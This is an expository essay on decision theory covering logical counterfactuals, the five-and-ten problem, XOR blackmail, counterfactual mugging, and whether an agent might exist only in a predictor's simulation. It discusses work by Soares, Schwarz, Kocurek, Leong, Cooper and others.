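A predictor only needs to know what the agent's function returns, but a deliberating agent needs to know what else would be true if the function returned something different. Suppose the function returns "take both boxes" in Newcomb's problem. To find out whether taking one box would be better, the agent has to suppose that the function returns "take one box", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being 7337. So the fixed output that gives the predictor a definite answer makes the agent's question harder. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is a *counterpossible*, and one about a fixed computation having a different output is a *logical counterfactual*.

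EDT uses only the probability of each outcome given each act, but if the agent is certain that it will not perform an act, that probability is 0/0, as it was for the hitchhiker with a perfect driver. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it ignores acts of probability zero. They note that EDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem unless the agent is certain beforehand that it will take two. An agent that is certain of this never considers taking one box, so it takes two.

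One remedy is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that would take its best option only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10, and repairing the damage costs $8. Given that it takes the $10, it has almost certainly been damaged, so it expects to end up with $2 and takes the $5 instead. The agent conditions correctly, since only a damaged agent of this kind ever takes the $10, but it wanted to know what it would gain by taking the $10 while undamaged.

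An agent could instead pick at random occasionally, so that taking $10 is no longer a sign of damage. But it would then sometimes pick the worse option by design. A random choice can also have different results from a deliberate one, especially if a predictor can tell the two choices apart.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities runs into a similar problem. In the *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Let A() be the amount the agent's program takes and U() the amount it receives, so U() always equals A(). The agent knows its own program and the rules of the problem.

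The program looks for proofs of sentences of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = *x*) and (A() = 10 → U() = *y*).

If it finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. The arrow is a *material conditional*, which is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. Now let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". We can reason about S as follows:

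1. Suppose there is a proof of S and the program finds it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the program takes $5.
3. It receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system of arithmetic that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
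7. So there is a proof of S. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes $5.

The agent has proved that taking $10 would leave it with nothing, although it would in fact have received $10. This is a *spurious counterfactual*. The proof contains no mistake, and S is true. The agent can also prove that it gets $10 if it takes $10. The two conditionals can both be true only because the agent never takes the $10, and it never does so because it has proved the conditional that says it would get nothing.

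Some designers add a *chicken rule*: if the agent ever proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act at once. If the agent could prove both that taking $10 brings $10 and that taking $10 brings nothing, it could prove that it won't take $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and its system of arithmetic would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the agent can't find a spurious proof that taking $10 brings nothing. But the rule can cause trouble in other problems, such as Troll Bridge, where a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it only because of such a rule. The agent then concludes, by an argument like the one above, that it should never cross.

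In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that searches in a different order. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some act leads to each one, and performs the first act it finds such a proof for. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome of $10. If there were a proof that taking $5 leads to $10, the program would take $5 and receive $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the system is sound, there is no such proof. There is an easy proof that taking $10 leads to $10, so the program takes $10.

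This program gets the best outcome that any of its own acts provably leads to, but it is less reliable when it evaluates another agent. Suppose the other agent always chooses Low, which is worth 1, although Med is worth 2 and High is worth 3. Since the agent provably never chooses Med, the program can prove that choosing Med would be worth 3. If the program considers Med before High, it picks Med as the agent's best option.

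Soares and Fallenstein mention other limits. The program must determine whether proofs exist, which no real computer can always do. It also finds no useful proofs if outcomes depend on chance, because no act then provably leads to a particular result. They regard the program as a definition of the best choice that an actual machine could only approximate.

We can defend material conditionals by denying that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, an agent doesn't know what it will do until it decides, and until then it works with whatever conditionals it can prove. Once it knows its choice, every conditional about the other acts becomes trivially true and stops being useful. This explains how deliberation can work without impossible suppositions. But the agent and an observer can no longer use the same standard, because an observer who can already work out that the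 agent will choose Low can't use these conditionals to explain why High would have been better.

### Supposing that the mathematics were different

A follower of FDT still supposes something impossible, that her function returns an output other than its actual one. In the world she imagines, she tries to change only what depends on that output, including other people's forecasts of it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. What a scribe writes when copying down the answers of a calculator in Paris depends on the calculator in this way. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way.

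A causal decision theorist represents dependence with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to every place where someone runs it. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, both players' acts depend on this node. Setting it to "cooperate" is better, because mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2 and mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1.

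They also describe an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. A player who defects alone gets 3, and one who cooperates alone gets 0. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to this opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If there is no arrow, defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating. The calculation is easy once the graph is drawn, but the recommendation depends on whether the graph includes the arrow, and nobody has a general method for deciding that. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the opponent may be running the algorithm in an unfamiliar programming language or in disguised code. It is also unclear how changing one algorithm's output should affect algorithms that are merely correlated with it.

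In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises three worries about the supposition itself:

- *Everything follows.* Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If suppositions work this way in FDT, then if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the large box would be empty, and it would also contain $1,000,000.
- *The probabilities are incoherent.* An agent making the supposition presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. These axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the agent's beliefs break the rules of probability.
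- *The supposition has no clear limits.* If FDT gave a different answer to one problem, it might also give different answers to others. FDT could then recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing differently in some unrelated problem.

MacAskill adds that if he tries to imagine the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines radically different laws of nature and no atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't want an agent to compare its options by imagining worlds like that.

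They answer that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This example is more reassuring about agents that don't yet know what their function returns than about an agent that has worked it out, because nobody knows whether the conjecture or its negation is the impossible one.

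Yudkowsky and Soares also compare an agent's suppositions to notes on scratch paper, which help it choose but don't have to describe a possible world. On this view, nothing has to make a logical counterfactual true. But we still need a reason to prefer suppositions in which the forecast changes to suppositions in which arithmetic becomes inconsistent.

Kocurek replies to Schwarz's second worry in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper from the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium. He distinguishes the logical words a theorist uses to describe an agent from those the agent uses in its own thinking. While the agent supposes something impossible, its own word "not" may lose its ordinary meaning, and it may be certain of both a sentence and what it calls the sentence's negation. The theorist's "not" still has its ordinary meaning, so the probabilities of a sentence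 and its negation, in the theorist's sense, add up to 1.

Kocurek thinks we can understand a counterpossible as reinterpreting its words. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, for example, we might let "+" stand for an operation whose results are one higher than those of addition. The agent then checks what else is true under reasonable interpretations that make the supposition true. This gives it a procedure, and the supposition no longer implies everything. Kocurek concedes that what counts as reasonable depends on the context. An agent facing a predictor still has much of the original problem, because it has to decide whether reinterpreting its own function should also change the forecast.

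### Supposing a different program

Kocurek explains why Schwarz's alternative supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", is often enough. Suppose a lottery's winning number is 7. The number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because a different number could have won. Similarly, the particular function an agent implements could not have returned anything else, but "my decision algorithm" might have referred to a different function. So the agent can suppose that its algorithm chose A without supposing anything false about mathematics.

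According to Kocurek, FDT needs counterpossibles only if the agent is certain that it would implement the same function even if its algorithm had chosen differently. People rarely know which function they implement, so this condition rarely holds for them. It may hold for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, or for a decision theorist who is certain that she would follow FDT whatever it recommended.

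An agent that has read its code can still suppose that the code was different. For example, a robot reads its program, finds that it is program A, and goes left, as A requires. Under a proposal called *policy-dependent source code*, if the robot had gone right, its program would not have been A, and it would have read something else. This avoids the contradiction of a robot that runs A but does not do what A requires. However, it also changes the past, because the robot's programmers would have had to write a different program, and something would have had to lead them to do so.

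Changing the past in a counterfactual can introduce irrelevant differences. Suppose that the robot has learned over many rounds that left pays $10 and right pays $5. The most plausible history in which someone built a robot that goes right despite this training might be one in which the payoff for going right has risen to $100. If the robot compares its options this way, it may go right for a reason unrelated to its actual rewards. Professor Procrastinate's case went wrong in a similar way, because supposing that he had accepted the review gave him a motivation he lacked.

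We can keep the change small by supposing that the program was A with one extra line that sends the robot right on this occasion. The rewards then stay the same, but the robot is imagining a version of itself with a built-in glitch. This is the other half of Schwarz's dilemma about supposing that someone chooses differently.

How far the change reaches also separates the decision theories. Schwarz, quoted in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, denies that CDT relies on the "impossible interventions" that Yudkowsky and Soares object to. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function returns "one box", which is perfectly possible. In CDT, this just doesn't affect the forecast. Another reader on LessWrong answers that it is no clearer which of these possible situations is closest to the actual one.

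Three cases show the differences. In the first, a predictor has read the agent's code. In the second, the agent faces a twin on the far side of the universe, whose designers independently arrived at the same program. The third is the *smoking lesion*, a standard example in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking.

| How the agent considers acting differently | Forecast based on its code | Independent twin's choice | Lesion |
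|---|---|---|---|
| Supposes a different act, as in CDT | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Learns that it is the kind of agent who acts differently | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Supposes that it had been given a different program | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Supposes that its function had a different output, as in FDT | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |

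In the second row, the agent's estimate of each thing changes, which makes this row a poor guide in the lesion case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer $1,000,000, and the chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. If learning that she is the kind of person who smokes makes a woman one percentage point more confident that she has the lesion, her expected loss is 0.01 × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $9,800. This is more than smoking is worth to her, so she gives it up, even though doing so does not improve her health. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes this objection to a version of FDT based on what an agent would expect on learning what its algorithm does.

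Supposing that the agent had a different program avoids that mistake and still allows the forecast to change. It also answers part of an argument in Yudkowsky and Soares. They consider an agent that asks "What if I made my decisions using a different function?" and object that the predictor forecasts the function the agent actually has, so the agent is again supposing something impossible. But if the agent had been given a different program from the start, a predictor who read its code would have read that program.

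The reply doesn't work for the independent twin. We have no reason to think that if our agent's designers had written a different program, the twin's designers would have too. We could insist on keeping the two programs identical, but nothing in the supposition requires us to hold their match fixed instead of the twin's actual code. FDT's impossible supposition is the only one in the table that changes the twin's choice without changing the lesion. This gives its supporters a reason to want it but doesn't show how to evaluate it.

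### Forgetting what kind of agent one is

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) proposes that an agent should set aside some of what it knows about itself. If we know every detail of an agent and its surroundings, only one choice is consistent with what we know, so there is nothing left to decide. Erasing the right information makes several choices consistent with what remains, and we can then compare them without supposing anything impossible.

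In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximises its winnings can take only the $10 without contradiction. Leong has the agent forget everything about itself except that it takes $5 with some probability *p* and $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are then 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which are highest when *p* is zero, so it takes the $10. It can't construct the spurious proof, because it no longer has the knowledge that the proof relied on. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its choice without forgetting it.

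In the transparent Newcomb problem with the full-box rule, the agent also has to erase the fact that it sees a full box, because that fact reveals that it will take only one box. It can then compare two groups: agents who see a full box and leave the $1,000, and agents who see an empty box and take the $1,000. To give the predictor something to forecast about the second group, Leong relies on responses to inputs that describe impossible situations.

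Erasing too much can also leave an agent unable to tell what an option is worth. Suppose agents who leave the small box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while agents who take both boxes can then choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that forgets it maximises its winnings no longer knows which later offer it would take, so taking both boxes could be worth $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong solves this by comparing policies that also cover the later choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, since leaving the small box yields at most $1,002,000.

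Erasure is the most natural of these remedies for someone judging an agent from outside, because she can ignore the agent's actual program and compare it with others. But Leong doesn't give a general rule for what to erase or how closely the imagined agents must resemble the real one. We also still have to know what else in the world would change with the agent's choice.

Leong thinks the answer depends partly on what the agent has been told. Suppose a predictor knows that two people will both choose A if each hears either "the other will choose A" or "the other will choose the same as you". The first message gives a person no reason to think the other's choice depends on hers, while the second does. If the predictor gives one person the first message and the other the second, they will disagree about whether their choices are linked, although both messages are true. On Leong's view neither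 person is mistaken, because a logical counterfactual describes what someone knows about the world and not the world alone.

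## Should an agent reason as though it might exist only in a prediction?

Leong's agents set aside some of what they know about themselves, but they still assume that they are really facing the choice. Some decision theorists would question that assumption too. To predict what someone would do in a situation, a predictor has to consider that person in it. If the predictor does this in enough detail, the person in the prediction may have no way of telling that the situation is only hypothetical.

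In an interview with Robert Wiblin, part of which appears in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines himself as Parfit's hitchhiker, standing at a cash machine in town and deciding whether to take out money for the driver. Perhaps he is at the machine, he says, "but maybe I'm inside the head of someone reasoning about me." In that case he is still in the desert, and deciding to pay gets him rescued. Christiano has also wondered whether we might exist only in the thoughts of someone in a real world. He regards disagreement over this idea as partly factual, because he is willing to ascribe more consciousness to imagined people than others are.

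Some defenders of UDT argue more generally that an agent's decision procedure can use only what is in the agent's mind, such as its observations and its picture of the possible worlds. The actual world is not in the agent's mind, so the procedure can't take it into account. Critics reply that an agent is a physical thing that carries out a procedure, not the abstract procedure itself, and that many procedures are never carried out. This seems right about agents, but it doesn't give them a way to tell whether they are physical, because an agent in a sufficiently detailed forecast would go through the same reasoning and conclude that it was.

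### A letter about termites

Soares, who worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses these doubts with an anonymous correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an email exchange from 2017. Their main example is *XOR blackmail*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or".

A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and would not pay. The letter explains this rule.

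With a perfect predictor, each of the four combinations of letter and termites is open to only one kind of agent.

| Letter | Termites | Who can be in this situation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Those who refuse | $1,000,000 |
| No | Yes | Those who pay | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | No | Those who pay | $1,000 |
| No | No | Those who refuse | $0 |

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Someone with a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while someone with a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Under a policy of paying, the letters go to people without termites, who then pay $1,000 each, and nobody's house is protected.

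A follower of EDT still pays. Once she has the letter, she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse because paying has no effect on the termites.

The problem doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, half of the refusers who receive the letter have termites, compared with about one in 10,000 of the payers. A follower of EDT therefore expects to lose $500,000 by refusing and about $1,100 by paying. Soares thinks 51% accuracy could be enough if termites cost far more than the predictor demands. At that accuracy, with a 1% chance of termites and a $1,000 demand, a follower of EDT would pay if termites cost more than about $1.26 million.

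Soares's correspondent suspects that such problems are contradictory when the predictor is perfect. The best strategy at the start is never to pay, but once someone has received the letter, paying seems best, because a payer who has the letter can't have termites. Soares answers that the recipient should still refuse, because the termites are either there or not and paying only loses her $1,000.

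Soares agrees, though, that the agent can bring about a contradiction, and thinks this is where her power comes from. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". A refuser never holds the letter in a house without termites. But if her house has none, the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter there to find out what she would do, and doesn't send it because she would refuse. Soares suggests that she think of herself as not yet sure whether her universe is contradictory. If she is holding a letter in a termite-free house, then by refusing she ensures that the situation never existed.

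Levinstein compares this with backward induction, where players also reason about a move that rational play never reaches. Soares goes further, saying that all decision-making works by creating contradictions. When we write a program to compare options and return the best one, we make it contradictory for the program to return any other. But such a program only has to consider impossible acts, while the refuser is considering whether the situation she already seems to be in is impossible, which is harder to accept.

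She doesn't need this doubt to refuse, however. CDT assumes she really has the letter and still recommends refusing, as does a simple comparison of the two policies. The predictor's task is also easier than with a hitchhiker who never reaches town, because a refuser does get the letter when she has termites. The predictor only has to forecast her response to something she could really receive.

### Paying after the coin has fallen

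An agent's doubts about whether it actually exists matter more in counterfactual mugging, where Omega's request is for $100 and the possible reward is $10,000. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, compared with zero for refusing. But when Omega asks for the money, the agent has already lost the toss, and paying only makes it $100 poorer.

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. So does timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, FDT and UDT superseded TDT because of failures like this one.

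The usual argument for paying in counterfactual mugging is that the agent would have committed to it beforehand, but an obvious objection is that it didn't. An agent that acts as though it had committed usually finds $1,000,000 in the large box in Newcomb's problem, whereas in counterfactual mugging it loses $100 by doing so once it has lost the toss. So a follower of CDT can agree to pay in every mugging that begins from now on and still refuse in one that has already begun.

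Soares thinks this compromise leaves an agent open to exploitation. In the MIRI exchange he cites *retrocausal blackmail*, in which a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million to deactivate it, and he releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after he obtains this code. If it follows CDT, it sees no benefit in becoming an agent that refuses, because nothing it does now can change the code he has. So he releases the virus and the AI pays. An AI that follows FDT would refuse to pay, so he would not release the virus.

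Others doubt that an agent has any duty to be consistent with its past self. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni appeals to Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, on which a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. On this view, an agent is not at fault just because it now rejects a plan that looked best before the toss.

An agent that might exist only in a forecast has another reason to pay that doesn't depend on past commitments. If the coin fell in the agent's favour, Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid, and may do this by running a detailed simulation in which the agent receives the request. An agent that has just received the request may therefore be the simulated one. Suppose it thinks this is as likely as not, and cares how much money the agent outside the simulation ends up with. Paying earns that agent $10,000 if the request is simulated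 and costs it $100 if the request is real. The expected gain is again $4,950, but the agent can now calculate it after Omega has asked.

The agent should pay if it thinks the probability that it is in the simulation is above 100/10,100 (just under 1%). It is then making an ordinary bet about where it is, whereas under the policy argument, it would be giving up money for the sake of a result that it knows did not occur.

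### Replacing the coin with a digit of π

Now suppose Omega uses the twentieth decimal digit of π. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on being told that it was even. Someone who has never calculated the digit may think odd and even equally likely, so that a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 by her estimate. But the digit is 6 in every possible world, so there is none in which she collects the $10,000.

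The instruction to follow the policy that looked best beforehand is unclear here, because it doesn't specify how much arithmetic the agent should treat as unknown. An agent who follows UDT will pay if her prior treats odd and even as equally likely, but will refuse if it already includes the right digit. Hardly anyone would pay over the first digit of π, and it is hard to say at which digit the advice should change. The agent could also have worked out the digit beforehand by thinking for longer, which she couldn't have done with the result of a coin toss. *Embedded Agency* lists *logical updatelessness*, the problem of combining UDT with uncertainty about mathematics, among the open problems of decision theory.

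The agent could still wonder whether it exists only in a forecast. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post, one participant suggests that a person Omega asks for money could be a computation that falsely believes the digit is even. Calculating the digit takes time, so when she decides, she is relying on her memory of the calculation, which might be wrong. If the digit is really odd, deciding to pay earns the reward. The participant wrongly gives the digit as 8, which shows that people can make this kind of mistake.

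Another participant answers with a passage from a 2023 draft by Martín Soto. When Omega uses a coin, it can run the agent's decision procedure, report a false result, and see what the agent does. The agent cannot tell by reasoning that the report is false. When Omega uses a digit of π instead, the agent can check the report by calculating the digit. If the digit is odd and Omega says that it is even, the agent may find the error and conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with the calculation too, and Soto thinks there is no principled way to decide which part of an agent's thinking counts as calculating the digit.

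The first participant replies that some part of the agent must be doing the calculation, so the idea at least makes sense in principle. Even if so, an agent with a corrupted calculation is a less reliable guide to what the healthy agent would do. Such an agent resembles Schwarz's walker, who heads for the cliff edge only because of a glitch in her brain.

The two reasons for paying can also lead to different choices here. Someone who has carefully checked the digit may think there is only a one in 10,000 chance that Omega is deceiving her about it. By the calculation for the coin, that chance would have to be almost 1% for paying to be worthwhile, so she refuses. A follower of UDT whose prior treated odd and even as equally likely would pay however carefully she had checked.

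### How a simulation can make CDT take one box

The possibility of being in a simulation can lead even a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as Aaronson and others have suggested. Suppose the predictor makes the prediction by simulating the agent, who can't tell whether she is the simulation or the original and thinks each equally likely. If she is the simulation, taking only the large box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is the original, taking both boxes brings her an extra $1,000. The expected gain is ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000 from taking only the large box and ½ × $1,000 = $500 from taking both, so she takes only the large box.

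Every step of this reasoning is causal. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that this distinguishes it from theories like FDT, in which the agent chooses as though she controls both her act and the forecast. Here she controls only one of them and doesn't know which. They ask whether the same approach works for predictors in general.

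Their second example is a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. We can imagine that she tosses a coin and fills the large box at random if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. An agent facing the boxes has to estimate the probability that it is the simulation, but it faces them once after heads and twice after tails.

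This has the same structure as the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, in which someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier waking, and must say how likely heads is. *Halfers* answer one half, because she was going to wake at least once either way. *Thirders* answer one third, because a third of expected wakings follow heads. In Newcomb's problem, a halfer gives probability ¼ to being the simulation, and a thirder gives ⅓.

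With $1,000 in the small box, both take only the large one. A small box containing $400,000 separates them.

| How the agent chooses | Gain from leaving a small box with $1,000 | Gain from leaving a small box with $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, as a halfer | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| CDT, as a thirder | $332,667 | $66,667 |
| Picks the best policy beforehand | $499,000 | $100,000 |

The thirder's figures are smaller than those in the last row but always have the same sign. Both the thirder and the agent who picks a policy beforehand leave the small box if it contains less than $500,000. The halfer leaves it only if it contains less than about $333,000. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that when other parties depend on the agent only through exact copies, the best policy to pick beforehand is always consistent with CDT combined with a general form of thirding.

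### Twins who are not quite copies

Cooper and colleagues extend this result to parties who are not exact copies. They describe another party by a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's policy and returns the other party's. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug that stops her forming new memories. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

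F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora behaves exactly as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she chose, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise, even if she isn't simulating anyone. Since Theodora chooses twice, there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea. As a thirder, Dorothea gives probability 1/7 to being the real one and 6/7 to being a simulation. The policy that is best to adopt in advance is then among those that CDT endorses.

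Only certain polynomial dependence functions can be translated exactly into simulations. If a function is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it more and more closely, and the best policies in these models approach the best policies in the original problem. If the function is differentiable, so that small changes in the agent's policy affect it at a definite rate, two other methods are available. One uses simulations that match the function near the agent's actual policy, and the other assigns the agent's beliefs without using simulations. The policies that are best beforehand are again among those that CDT endorses.

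Cooper and colleagues show that the approach fails for some discontinuous dependence functions, for which no reasonable theory of where the agent might be lets CDT always recommend the best policy. Discontinuous rules are plausible. For example, Omega might reward anyone whose chance of paying is above one half, so that the reward jumps from nothing to $10,000 at that point. The approach also requires the other parties' actions at different times to be independent once their policies are fixed, an assumption that Cooper and colleagues show is necessary.

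Moreover, the theorems show only that the best policy is among those CDT endorses. CDT may endorse bad policies as well. Suppose a driver passes two junctions that look the same and can't remember whether he has passed one already. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. He should drive past both. But suppose his policy is to turn off. He can then be sure that he is at the first junction, since he would never get to the second. If he drove on just this once, he would turn off at the next junction and get 0 instead of 1. So CDT gives him no reason to change, and he gets 1 when he could have had 2.

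### Forecasts with nobody in them

The simulation argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the original. Suppose each cares only about herself, and the predictor will shut down the simulation as soon as the simulated agent chooses. If she is the simulation, she gains nothing from either choice. If she is the original, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking both boxes therefore gets her $500 more on average. Soares's correspondent similarly says in the MIRI exchange that someone who cares about her own future and not about other instances of herself should do whatever CDT recommends given what she has learned.

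A defender can reply that this is an objection to the agent's values, not to the reasoning. But twins in a prisoner's dilemma are usually selfish in this way, and many people find it as clear that exact twins should cooperate as that one should take only the large box. Each twin may also know which one she is, for example because one has a blue hat and the other a red one. If the hats don't affect how they think, their choices remain closely linked.

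Predictors also often make their forecasts without simulating the agent. A predictor might read a person's genes or, like the one in MacAskill's example, know only where she comes from. Even a predictor who examines an agent's program may not need to run it. An agent who knows that the predictor works in one of these ways has no reason to think she is a simulation, so this argument gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

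Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the forecast. If only behavior determines what counts as me, and the forecast always matches what I do, perhaps I should treat it as a copy of myself. This keeps the recommendation to take one box, but it makes the agent's doubt about whether she exists only in a prediction much harder to understand. A person can wonder whether she is in a computer, because someone in a computer might have experiences like hers. It is hard to see what it would mean for her to wonder whether she is the word "one" in a predictor's notebook. The probability in the calculation then seems to measure how strongly the forecast depends on her, rather than how likely she is to be in a particular place.

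### Existing and being actual

The most direct objection is that whoever is deliberating must exist. This doesn't refute the simulation argument, because a simulated agent exists too. The computer that runs her and the events inside it are part of the actual world. She is right to think that she exists and wrong only about her surroundings, such as whether there is a cash machine in front of her.

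The objection is much stronger against the idea that an agent might be *merely* counterfactual. Soares himself says that the real world is never contradictory, and that only predictions can put an agent in a contradictory situation. If the prediction contains no thinker, nobody is in that situation. An agent that always assumes it is actual will therefore never be wrong, because there are no non-existent agents who could make that assumption falsely.

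This is a good reason for an agent to be confident that it exists, but assuming so can still leave the actual agent with an empty box, because a predictor may ask how an agent that thinks this way would respond to a full one. So Soares's advice is easier to defend as a rule for choosing than as a claim about probability. A refuser with a letter can choose her response by what it leads to wherever a predictor considers it, including in situations that never arise, without giving any credence to being in an impossible house.

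When an agent learns how a coin has landed, we usually say that it rules out the worlds where the coin landed the other way. We could say instead that it stops caring what happens in them. An agent that kept caring would pay Omega even if it had no doubt about where it was. However, the rules of probability don't require an agent to care about worlds that it knows are not actual, and a critic can decline to.

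Lewis's view of actuality makes such worlds seem less remote. He argued in 1970 that "actual" works like "here". Just as everyone is right to call the place where she is "here", the inhabitants of every possible world are right to call their own world actual. Anyone who thinks "I am actual" is therefore trivially right. If actuality were instead a special property of one world, people in other worlds would have the same evidence that their world had it as we have for ours, so we could not be sure that ours did. On Lewis's account, an agent can wonder which world it is in, but not whether it is actual.

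Together with Lewis's modal realism, this view invites a different kind of scepticism. If other worlds are as real as ours, there are real people whose experiences have matched mine so far and whose next breakfast will poison them, contrary to all past experience. It isn't obvious why I should expect not to be one of them. Lewis answered that everyone already accepts that these disasters are possible, and that calling other worlds real gives us no new evidence that they will happen in ours.

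If modal realism is true, paying in a counterfactual mugging benefits a real person, because somewhere someone very like the agent won the toss. But modal realism doesn't support paying when the mugging depends on a digit of π, because there is no world where the digit is odd. There is also no world where the predictor never errs and a refuser has the letter in a house without termites. A participant in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* remarks that modal realism suits UDT when the uncertainty is about ordinary events, but that it is unclear what picture of reality would suit uncertainty about mathematics.

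In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano recommends considering both what a decision leads to directly and what would follow if other people had believed you would make it. Someone tempted to reveal a secret might do some good by telling it, but if her friends had known that she reveals secrets, they would never have told her this one. She can take that into account while being quite sure that she doesn't exist only in a friend's prediction. People forecast one another all the time, but usually in too little detail for anyone to mistake the forecast for her own life.

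## What if a different choice means never having existed?

In the cases so far, a predictor who disliked its forecast left a box empty or abandoned a traveller in the desert. It could also decline to create the person. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB (2011) imagines a chooser who owes her existence to a forecast. The essay started a long argument on LessWrong about whether that should matter to her.

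### Prometheus and the blueprints

Omega shows a woman two boxes, A and B, each containing $100. She may take both or only B, she keeps whatever she takes, and her choice has no other consequences. Before she chooses, Omega truthfully tells her that a god called Prometheus once went through a large set of blueprints for human embryos. He created every embryo he guessed would grow into someone who would take only B in this situation, and he filed the other blueprints away. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

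If she takes both boxes, she gets $200 instead of $100. She already exists, and her choice can't change that. Prometheus will have guessed wrong about her, but he can't punish her for it. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes.

Those who argue for taking only B consider the blueprints as a group. Suppose that Prometheus created 99% of the people who would take one box and 1% of those who would take both, and that the woman values living $1,000,000 more than never having lived. A policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,100 = $990,099, and one of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,200 = $10,002. One commenter argues that Prometheus hands out life just as the predictor in Newcomb's problem hands out the million, so people who take one box for the million should take one box here too.

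HonoreDB acknowledges that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. The argument has much less force for them. It also becomes a different argument if Prometheus forecasts by running detailed simulations, because the woman may then be in one of them while he is still deciding whether to create her.

### Nobody finds the box empty

The problem closely resembles the transparent Newcomb problem under the full-box rule, with existence in place of the million. But an agent in the transparent problem may see an empty box, so her policy includes a response to it. The woman can never discover that Prometheus has filed her away, so she needs no response to that outcome and has two policies to compare instead of four.

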